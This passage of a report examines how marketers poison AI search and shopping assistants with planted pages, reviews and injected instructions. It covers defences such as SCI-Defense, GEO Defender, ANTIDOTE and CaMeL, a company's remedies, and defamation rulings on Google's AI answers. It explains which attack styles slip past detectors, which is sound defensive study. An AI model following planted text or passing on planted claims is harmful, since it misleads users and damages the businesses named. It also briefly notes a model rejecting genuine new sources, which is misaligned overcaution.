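The last row gives an idea of how much defences can reduce the system's usefulness. Phantom, which tries to make the system refuse to answer, failed completely when there was no defence. Yet with RobustRAG, the system gave fewer correct answers and refused 14% of the questions. With TrustRAG, it never refused in that test, but it also gave fewer correct answers. Questions that require facts from two passages are likely to be difficult for this approach, since neither passage is enough by itself.

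Voting also protects only against a minority of planted passages. If three of the five passages in the context come from the marketer, Velmora wins the vote. And if only one trade magazine reports a real product recall, the vote could suppress that report. These risks are tolerable for factual questions with many correct sources, but a small supplier may have only two or three pages about it.

### Detecting sales techniques

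Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, look for persuasion instead of instructions or falsehood. A language model reads each product listing or web page and scores it from 0 to 1 on five devices: appeals to authority, social proof, urgency, comparisons that disparage rivals, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. With *m* as the highest of these scores, the overall score is

$$S=\max\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{5}w_j s_j,\; b(m)\Big),\qquad b(m)=0.5+0.6\,(m-0.65)\ \text{ if } m\ge 0.65$$

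and *b*(*m*) is zero otherwise. The *w_j* are fixed weights. A page with one device at 0.8 gets at least 0.59, which is above the threshold of 0.55, while a highest score of 0.7 gives only 0.53. So one forceful device is usually enough. Two smaller checks look for unnatural strings and exaggerated relevance. The system moves a flagged page to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason, which a seller could then contest.

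The researchers generated 1,152 attacks on rankings of products and web pages. In one, a listing for an engine hose rose from tenth place to first after the attacker added a made-up buyer's story in which named competitors performed badly. *SCI-Defense* detected 89.6% of attacks written as step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those written as reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had pushed a product or page into the top three.

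Honest sellers also fared better under *SCI-Defense* than under blunter methods. In a smaller comparison, it pushed 0.6% of honest items out of the top three, compared with 4.0% when a model paraphrased every listing and 4.5% when every listing was cut to 500 characters. However, a 1.2% false-alarm rate means that 12,000 of every million honest texts would be wrongly flagged, and Yu and colleagues warn that a large catalogue would see many false flags.

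The method depends on the attacker's text sounding like a sales pitch. It caught 70% of rewritten listings with invented quotations but only 2.7% of those with added statistics, and almost none that claimed a product suited every use. Detection fell to 50% against the step-by-step attacks on web pages, where the tone is less commercial. A flat statement that Brackenholt's trays failed a test uses none of the five devices strongly, so the filter would probably let it through. The attacks, the ranking and the detection also all used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a model may detect its own style more easily than another's. TopCited.ai, listed among the researchers' affiliations, already uses the system.

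### When honest optimisation looks like an attack

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) introduces GEO-DefenseBench, which tests defences against pages rewritten to attract citations. For each query, the researchers took ten real web pages and rewrote one, using seven published GEO methods in turn. Their defence, GEO Defender, has two parts. A reranker learns to place the original version and other relevant pages above the rewritten one. The model also receives a short library of advice about sources, which another model compiles by comparing successful and failed defences.

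Without a defence, five recent models used the rewritten page as a source in 50.3% of answers on average. GEO Defender reduced this to 6.2%, and answer quality hardly changed. With it, the models' use of other pages was 94% of its level with clean results, compared with 88% without a defence. GEO Defender also worked on four rewriting methods excluded from training. A fixed safety prompt reduced use of the rewritten page only to 47.0% of answers. The prompt did somewhat better on GPT-5.5, but partly because it made the model use fewer sources of any kind.

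The test counts rewritten pages as attacks even though they stay faithful to the facts of the originals. Li and colleagues accept that optimisation and manipulation differ in intent rather than mechanism. A reranker can't detect intent, so if Brackenholt moves its certificates to the top of its page and adds accurate delivery figures, the defence might demote the page. Since any use of a rewritten page counts as a success for the attacker, a perfect defence score would mean that models never used the rewritten pages, despite their accuracy. An operator could justify that for a site with a record of deception, but hardly for every page that someone has edited to be easier to quote.

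### Counting a repeated claim once

A campaign gains much of its influence through repetition, and *ANTIDOTE* (Hou, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tries to remove that advantage. Part of its system extracts claims about specific features, such as battery life, from a product's reviews. It discards general praise, groups claims that mean the same thing and records only whether each claim is present. Twenty reviews that praise the battery in different words then count as one favourable claim.

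The researchers used reviews from two Chinese shopping sites, JD and Taobao. They took the lowest-ranked product in each category and inserted fabricated claims about its features into a growing share of its reviews.

| Reviews with a fabricated claim | GPT-5.5, no defence | GPT-5.5, with consolidation | Qwen3.5, no defence | Qwen3.5, with consolidation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 places gained | 10 | 18 | 12 |
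| 60% | 28 | 13 | 33 | 14 |
| 100% | 40 | 14 | 44 | 16 |

The false claims still worked, but repeating them added little to their effect. This matches the design's aim, which doesn't include checking whether a claim is true. The full system, which also searches for a wider range of products, increased the text processed per request from about 87,000 tokens to 197,000 and the waiting time from 20 to 34 seconds. The review-reading part alone added only three seconds, and a shop could do that work in advance.

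The same rule could hurt a company under attack, because the system keeps favourable and unfavourable claims separate and ignores how many people made each. If 200 customers report that Brackenholt's trays don't leak and the marketer posts one complaint that they do, the profile shows one claim on each side. The tests covered only promotion, so they don't show how a ranking model would treat such a profile.

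### Warnings in the prompt and checks on the answer

The easiest defence to add is a paragraph of instructions. In their SearchGEO test, Chen and colleagues instructed three of the models to examine sources, compare claims across pages and watch for injections. They also ran the models inside the standard configuration of OpenClaw, the open-source assistant.

| Attack success | No defence | Defence prompt | OpenClaw's standard setup |
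|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The warning prompt made attacks less successful against every model but did not stop them completely for any. It is still worth adding because any operator can do so in minutes. However, the figures count only successful attacks, so they don't show whether the warning also made models reject genuine newcomers, a mistake that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made with OpenClaw.

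The last column shows that a safeguard may not carry over from one model to another. OpenClaw's setup raised the success rate of forged-authority attacks on Gemini 3 Flash by 31.8 percentage points but lowered it on the other two models. The researchers didn't isolate the cause, so an operator has to test the combination of model and setup it uses.

Checking the finished answer seems even less promising. The Cornell Tech researchers compared reports that named the planted target with clean reports on the same question. On average, these pairs were more alike than pairs of clean reports on different questions within one topic. That standard is easy to meet, since different questions naturally produce different reports. But an operator wouldn't normally have a clean version to compare with, and one added restaurant changes very little of a long report.

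### Protecting actions without protecting answers

Some defences limit the consequences if retrieved text fools the model. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts the information the plan needs. Ordinary software runs the plan and checks each action against the operator's rules. *ASIDE* describes such systems as complementary to changes inside the model, because they work outside it to control the flow of instructions and data.

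Suppose the purchasing manager asks an agent to research tray suppliers and email a summary. The plan says to search, read the results, write a summary and send it to the manager's address. A page may contain an order to send the bakery's contracts to a stranger, but the plan has no such step, and reading the page can't add one. For a request *q* and any two sets of retrieved text *z* and *z′*, the choice of actions *A* stays the same:

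$$p(A\mid q,z)=p(A\mid q,z')$$

This protection has a major advantage over training because it doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack. But the wording of the summary still depends on *z*. If the forum comment says that Brackenholt's trays failed a food-safety test, the second model may extract that sentence, and the software will deliver it to the right person. Brackenholt would then lose the order even though every step followed the rules and the bakery's contracts stayed safe.

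Controls on actions can still help a named organisation when the harm comes from a payment. If an attacker plants a false notice that Brackenholt has changed banks, a rule that allows payments only to the account on file keeps the bakery's money from the fraudster, and Brackenholt gets paid. The rule helps less when the manager asks the agent to order from the best supplier, because the agent has to choose based on what it reads. The operator can restrict the agent to approved suppliers, but if Velmora is on the list, Brackenholt can still lose the order to it because of a false complaint.

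Chen and colleagues argue that most existing defences target instructions and largely fail to address manipulated evidence. They recommend tracking where claims come from, testing whether agreeing sources are independent, and tracing citations back to their origin. An operator would have to run these checks for every question, while an attacker needs to publish only a few pages. The checks could reveal that three reports of leaking trays share one author, but they couldn't establish whether a single anonymous complaint is true.

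## Correction, platform rules and legal responsibility

If an assistant tells a bakery that Brackenholt's trays failed a food-safety test, Brackenholt can try to get the answer changed or to hold someone responsible. Both are easier when the claim is specific and false. Brackenholt has much less to complain about if the assistant only stops recommending it, because an answer can praise Velmora without saying anything false about Brackenholt.

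### Measuring how often the answer is wrong

A screenshot proves that an assistant gave a false answer once. To find out how often it does so, Brackenholt has to ask the question many times in fresh sessions. If the claim appears in a share *p* of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A few clean answers are weak evidence that a claim is absent. If the claim appears in 5% of answers, three tries give only a 14% chance of seeing it at least once, and it takes 59 tries to reach 95%.

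Estimating the rate also takes many tries. If the claim turns up in 3 of 20 answers, the rate is 15%, but a standard 95% interval runs from 5% to 36%. With 30 of 200, the interval narrows to 11% to 21%. Even then, the figure applies only to that wording of the question on that assistant. A buyer may word it differently or have a stored preference that changes the answer.

A comparison brand, like the category leaders that Tang and colleagues used, makes the figures more useful. If Brackenholt's mention rate and a similar supplier's both fall, the assistant has probably changed for everyone. Brackenholt should choose the comparison brand before seeing the results. In their first test, Tang and colleagues chose four of the nine leading brands after seeing which ones the answers named most often, which favoured those brands.

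The records matter if there is a dispute. In *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, a German lawyer's account of a recent ruling, Pfitzer (2026) recommends keeping screenshots with the search terms, date and time. A Munich case supports this advice. Google would not concede that the disputed answers had appeared, and the court relied on emails with the answers attached and a printout of a whole results page.

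### Getting the answer changed

Brackenholt can then check the cited pages for the claim. It should also search the web for the claim's wording, since an assistant may not cite the page that influenced it. If the source is a forum comment, Brackenholt can ask the forum to delete it. Deletion may take at least a few days to have any effect, as Liu and colleagues found in their live test. They could delete their own posts, but Brackenholt has to persuade a moderator, who may think the comment is genuine.

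Reports to the operator have had mixed results. Google told The Washington Post that it had acted on several fraudulent phone numbers. Reporting was less effective in the Munich case, according to the timeline in PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. Two publishing companies sent Google a lawyer's letter on 2 February 2026. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, so the companies used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar answer, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

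Some later answers warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious companies. Google attributed the disappearance of the disputed text to a machine-learning revision, so it is unclear whether the complaint helped. Court cases are also a poor guide to how complaints usually turn out, because a company whose complaint succeeds has no reason to sue.

The other common advice is to publish clear, consistent facts. Accurate texts weakened attacks in the benchmark by Zhang, Xin and colleagues, but adding them in bulk to a laboratory collection is very different from updating a supplier's own website. A page about the specific accusation, with the real test certificate, would at least give a search something relevant to find, but it would also repeat the accusation to people who hadn't heard it.

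| Step | Evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | Ordinary sampling statistics | Other wordings and other users' settings |
| Have the source page removed | Deletion worked slowly, if at all, in the first days of one live test | How soon assistants drop a stranger's page |
| Report the answer to the operator | Individual successes and failures | How often reports work |
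| Publish accurate pages | Laboratory collections with many correct texts | The effect of a company's own pages |
| Publish a file for language models | No citation advantage in a large survey | The effect on a false answer |

Trade guides recommend similar steps. *Brand Protection In AI Search* (Korobka, 2026), for example, advises monitoring, fixes and abuse reports. The advice is sensible, but a company that pays for this work should ask for measurements of AI answers from before and after it, with a comparison brand.

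### Files written for language models

Qian and colleagues reviewed the evidence on llms.txt, a file in which a company can describe itself to AI systems, and found little to recommend it as a remedy. In a commercial survey of nearly 300,000 domains, about 10% had the file, and they had no detectable advantage in citations. According to Google's documentation, its search engine ignores the file when ranking pages. Google's Chrome browser offers an optional check of the file, but the check flags only server errors and treats a missing file as not applicable.

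The survey compared sites at a single point in time, so it can't rule out that a particular company benefits. A bigger problem is that most of these files seem to go unread.

If assistants start reading the files, they may have to ignore Brackenholt's statement that its trays are safe. In the pilot test by Qian and colleagues, a false file changed nearly all of the model's answers. When the researchers passed on only the file's links, they found no confirmed case of the model giving the planted answer, though one response remained unclear. They recommend treating both prose and links as untrusted, and seeking independent confirmation of high-stakes claims. Under those rules, assistants would give little weight to Brackenholt's statement, but the file could still point them to the laboratory certificate, which is probably its best use.

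### Google's spam policy

Southern (June 2026) reported in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* that Google's spam policies now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. Brackenholt can cite this rule when it reports Velmora's paid articles. The rule doesn't apply to other companies' assistants, and enforcing it against a page doesn't by itself correct an answer that has already repeated the page.

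Southern uses the Cornell Tech experiments by Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov to explain why enforcement at the source is difficult. Google could demote a whole thread because of one planted comment, but that would punish the forum and hide the genuine comments too. To act only on the planted comment, it would have to tell a marketer from a satisfied customer.

Paid articles pose the same problem on a larger scale. Tang and colleagues write that each one reads as an ordinary article and that the accounts do not reveal their connection. A reviewer who judges one article at a time would miss the connection, because it becomes visible only across many accounts. For 98 of 175 lesser-known clients, accounts posted about the client in the same weeks more often than chance would predict.

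Tang and colleagues therefore recommend looking at accounts and platforms as well as text. A company such as Baidu is well placed to do this because it runs both an assistant and the publishing platform that the assistant cites. A search engine that uses someone else's forum can access the public posts but not the login records that could link two accounts. Stricter rules about wording would be easier to apply, but the Chinese network changed its titles after its format appeared on television.

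### Who might be liable

Defamation is, roughly, a false statement of fact that harms someone's reputation when it reaches other people. The marketer wrote the comment about Brackenholt, the forum published it, and the operator's assistant passed it on. Whether each is liable depends mainly on who made the statement, whether they were at fault, whether they had been told it was false, and whether the law protects them from liability for other people's content.

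The fault requirement varies by jurisdiction. In the United States, a public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Adams (2026) explains in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* that Tennessee's general definition of defamation also includes negligence, which is easier to prove. According to Pfitzer, a German court can order a defendant to stop without finding any fault.

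Once an operator has been told that a claim is false, it can no longer plead ignorance. An operator that keeps repeating the claim after receiving a laboratory certificate that contradicts it is in a weaker legal position than one that did not know the claim was false.

Online forums have some legal immunity for what their users post because they can't check every post before it appears. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online platforms from liability for content that others provide. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act gives hosts a conditional exemption, which they can lose if they learn of illegal content and leave it up. It is disputed whether an AI assistant's answer still counts as someone else's content.

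Eugene Volokh, a law professor who has written widely on AI defamation, discusses why Section 230 doesn't cover AI-generated falsehoods in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). American courts haven't settled the point. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) describes courts as increasingly reluctant to apply the immunity to generative AI, at least when a defendant seeks early dismissal. Google's motion to dismiss the Starbuck case relied on arguments other than Section 230.

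### German courts treat the answer as Google's own

The most detailed ruling so far is Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), issued on 28 May. When users typed the name of an online bookshop, Google suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview then began with "Yes" and linked the bookshop's owners to fraud, subscription traps and invented phone calls. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about other companies, didn't mention the owners.

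Google argued that it was only displaying third-party information, and pointed to real customer complaints about the publishers. The court held that the overview was Google's own statement. It gave several reasons:

- The overview was in its own words, with its own structure and advice to readers.
- It connected the publishers to companies that none of the linked pages connected them to.
- Google chose to offer the feature and controls its algorithms.
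- People can use the internet without AI summaries, so the reasons for protecting ordinary search engines do not apply.

The court also rejected the argument that readers could check the links. Newspapers can be liable for a false front-page headline even if the article inside corrects it, and the judges applied the same reasoning to an overview that makes sense by itself. They banned most of the disputed claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

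SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) adds that switching off one false answer was not enough, because the system could generate a similar one. This helps a named organisation, since an assistant rarely repeats itself word for word. However, the ruling is preliminary, and Foo's *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reported that Google would appeal.

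In September, the regional court in Aachen followed the Munich reasoning in a case about Google's AI Mode. AI Mode's answers had attributed another former professor's suspension, criminal conviction and employment disputes to a doctor. The doctor complained to Google the day he learned of it, but Google said it would take no action. A lawyer's letter also failed. The court banned the statements less than four weeks after the first complaint, and noted that Google could have discovered the error by checking the doctor's objections with its own AI.

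PPC Land reports that a Frankfurt court dismissed a case against Google in September 2025 over an overview about a medical procedure. The court accepted that Google could be liable for false overviews, but it did not consider this one false when read in full.

### Three American lawsuits

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, is the closest real counterpart to Brackenholt. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims* reports that the company's sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. No government had ever sued the company, but former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that it had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices.

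The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes a complaint about one cancelled contract worth $150,000. The post describes this case as considerably stronger than earlier ones because Wolf River appears not to be a public figure and appears to have evidence of financial loss. Wolf River put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. A few documented cancellations are not enough to establish those figures.

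In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The judge did not rule on the claims themselves.

The activist Robby Starbuck complained to Google in December 2023 and wrote to its legal department twice in the summer of 2025. His lawsuit lists 22 later outputs, including false accusations of sexual assault and a shooting. In July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case. Delaware courts ask only whether success is possible at this stage, and Google assumed for the motion that an AI output can be defamatory, so the ruling leaves the main legal question open.

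Part of Starbuck's evidence is output from Google's AI stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that he also relies on the chatbot's output for his claim that Google deliberately biased it against him. Before the parties had exchanged evidence, the judge wouldn't rule out that the system could examine its own programming. A chatbot's account of itself is weak evidence, especially in a case about its false statements, so Brackenholt would do better to request the operator's logs.

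The third plaintiff, James Keene, says AI Overviews described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Illinois let part of his case proceed in September. Google had pointed to a disclaimer that AI "may include mistakes", but whether it had appeared was in dispute. Keene has to prove actual malice, so in his amended complaint of 14 October he stresses that he told Google about the errors in May 2025 and that false statements continued until late September 2026.

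| Case | Latest reported step | Alleged or established source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Back in Minnesota state court, January 2026 | Cited pages did not contain the claim, according to the company |
| Starbuck v. Google | Motion to dismiss denied, July 2026 | The AI invented the claims and their sources, according to Starbuck |
| Keene v. Google | Amended complaint, October 2026 | The cited Wikipedia article did not contain the claim, according to Keene |
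| Publishers v. Google, Munich | Injunction, May 2026; Google announced an appeal | The AI confused different companies |
| Doctor v. Google, Aachen | Injunction, September 2026 | The AI confused two professors |

None of these cases depends on planted text. The plaintiffs' strongest argument is usually that the false claim doesn't appear in any of the cited pages, and a company targeted by a planted comment can't make that argument.

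### Applying the tests to the marketer's comment

Suppose that Brackenholt's trays have never failed a test and the marketer knows it. The bakery's assistant might use the comment in three ways.

| What the assistant writes | Who made the false statement | Brackenholt's case against the operator |
|---|---|---|
| One anonymous commenter reports a failed test, and no other source confirms it | The marketer | Weak |
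| Brackenholt's trays failed a food-safety test | The marketer, and arguably the operator | Uncertain |
| The trays failed a test and the company recalled them, though no page mentions a recall | The marketer for the test, the operator for the recall | Strong |

The marketer is the most obvious defendant in every version, and Velmora may be responsible too if the marketer was working for it. No immunity protects someone who writes a deliberate lie. Brackenholt's practical difficulty is finding out who is behind a pseudonymous account. The forum is probably immune in the United States. In the European Union, Brackenholt should send the forum the laboratory's results, since the forum could lose its exemption if it then leaves an unlawful comment up.

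The operator's liability is harder to decide in the second version. Several of the Munich court's reasons still apply, because the assistant presents the accusation as fact in its own words. But the court worried that the publishers would have nobody to sue if Google were not liable, since no website had made the disputed claims. Brackenholt can at least pursue the marketer or the forum. The court also said that Google could have checked its overview against the linked pages. Here the answer would pass that check, because the accusation is on the page.

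An American court would face a similar question under Section 230, because the accusation came from someone else but the assistant removed the attribution. The attribution in the first version helps the operator, but it isn't a complete defence everywhere, since repeating another person's defamatory claim can itself be defamation.

Notifying the operator could change the result in all three. If Brackenholt sends the operator the certificate and the assistant still reports a failed test a month later, the operator can't easily say that it had no reason to doubt the comment. Brackenholt should therefore send a specific complaint with proof before it sues. If it sues in England, the Defamation Act 2013 also requires it, as a business, to show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious financial loss, which is difficult for a company that never hears about its lost orders.

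### Trademarks and invented attributions

If the assistant only recommends Velmora, Brackenholt has no obvious defamation claim. Brackenholt might try trademark law when an answer uses its name to sell a rival's product, but a Berlin ruling of 1 June 2026 makes that harder against an assistant's operator. In that case, as SKW Schwarz describes it, Google's AI Overviews named a company's perfumes and linked to sellers of cheaper "scent twins". The court held that Google had not used the trademarks in its own advertising, because users would see the answer as search information, every statement had a link, and Google doesn't sell perfume.

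The Berlin and Munich rulings are reasonably consistent, because the Berlin texts stayed close to the search results, while the Munich overview added accusations that weren't in them. This distinction weakens Brackenholt's position, since an assistant that faithfully repeats Velmora's planted promotion looks more like the Berlin case. Brackenholt would have an easier claim against Velmora itself. In the United States, for example, the Lanham Act lets a company sue a competitor for false advertising.

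Publishers have brought trademark claims over words they did not write. Dow Jones and the New York Post sued the AI search company Perplexity in October 2024, alleging that it attributed made-up text to their publications. Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster made a similar allegation when they sued Perplexity in September 2025. These claims concern the kind of false attribution that the EBU's journalists found in their tests, rather than text that an outsider planted.

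### What regulators have done

A regulator can act against hidden promotion without Brackenholt having to prove how many orders it lost. China has gone furthest in doing this. Tang and colleagues note that a 2024 enforcement guide applies the disclosure rule in China's Advertising Law to unlabelled online content that promotes goods or services. After the March 2026 broadcast, the Cyberspace Administration of China began a campaign against the misuse of AI. A bulletin from the campaign's second phase listed malicious marketing through GEO as a form of AI data poisoning.

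The campaign has targeted individual vendors and articles, but the business runs through networks of accounts. Vendors are easy to find, because 264 of the accounts that Tang and colleagues studied have published 2,628 articles advertising GEO services since 2025. Yet the number of accounts active each month did not fall after the broadcast, which suggests that removing single articles has not made the business unprofitable.

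The United States, the European Union and Britain have broader consumer rules that could apply to the same conduct. The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews, in force since October 2024, bans businesses from writing or selling reviews attributed to people who don't exist or never used the product. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans fake reviews and paid editorial content that conceals the payment. Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also bans fake reviews and requires sites that publish reviews to take reasonable steps against fake ones.

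Lawmakers wrote these rules with human readers in mind. Velmora's use of an invented café owner probably breaks at least one of them, although a forum thread may not count as a review site under the American rule. The rules apply less clearly to an accurate but unlabelled article that hardly anyone reads except AI systems. A regulator would have to argue that the article misled buyers who saw only the assistant's summary, which no longer carried any sign of who had paid.

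European AI regulation currently offers little direct help to a company that an AI answer has falsely accused. The Munich court noted that the EU's AI Act provides only for a complaint to a market authority and leaves national remedies as they are. The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's AI content practices in December 2025, but PPC Land describes its subject as lost traffic and payment for publishers.
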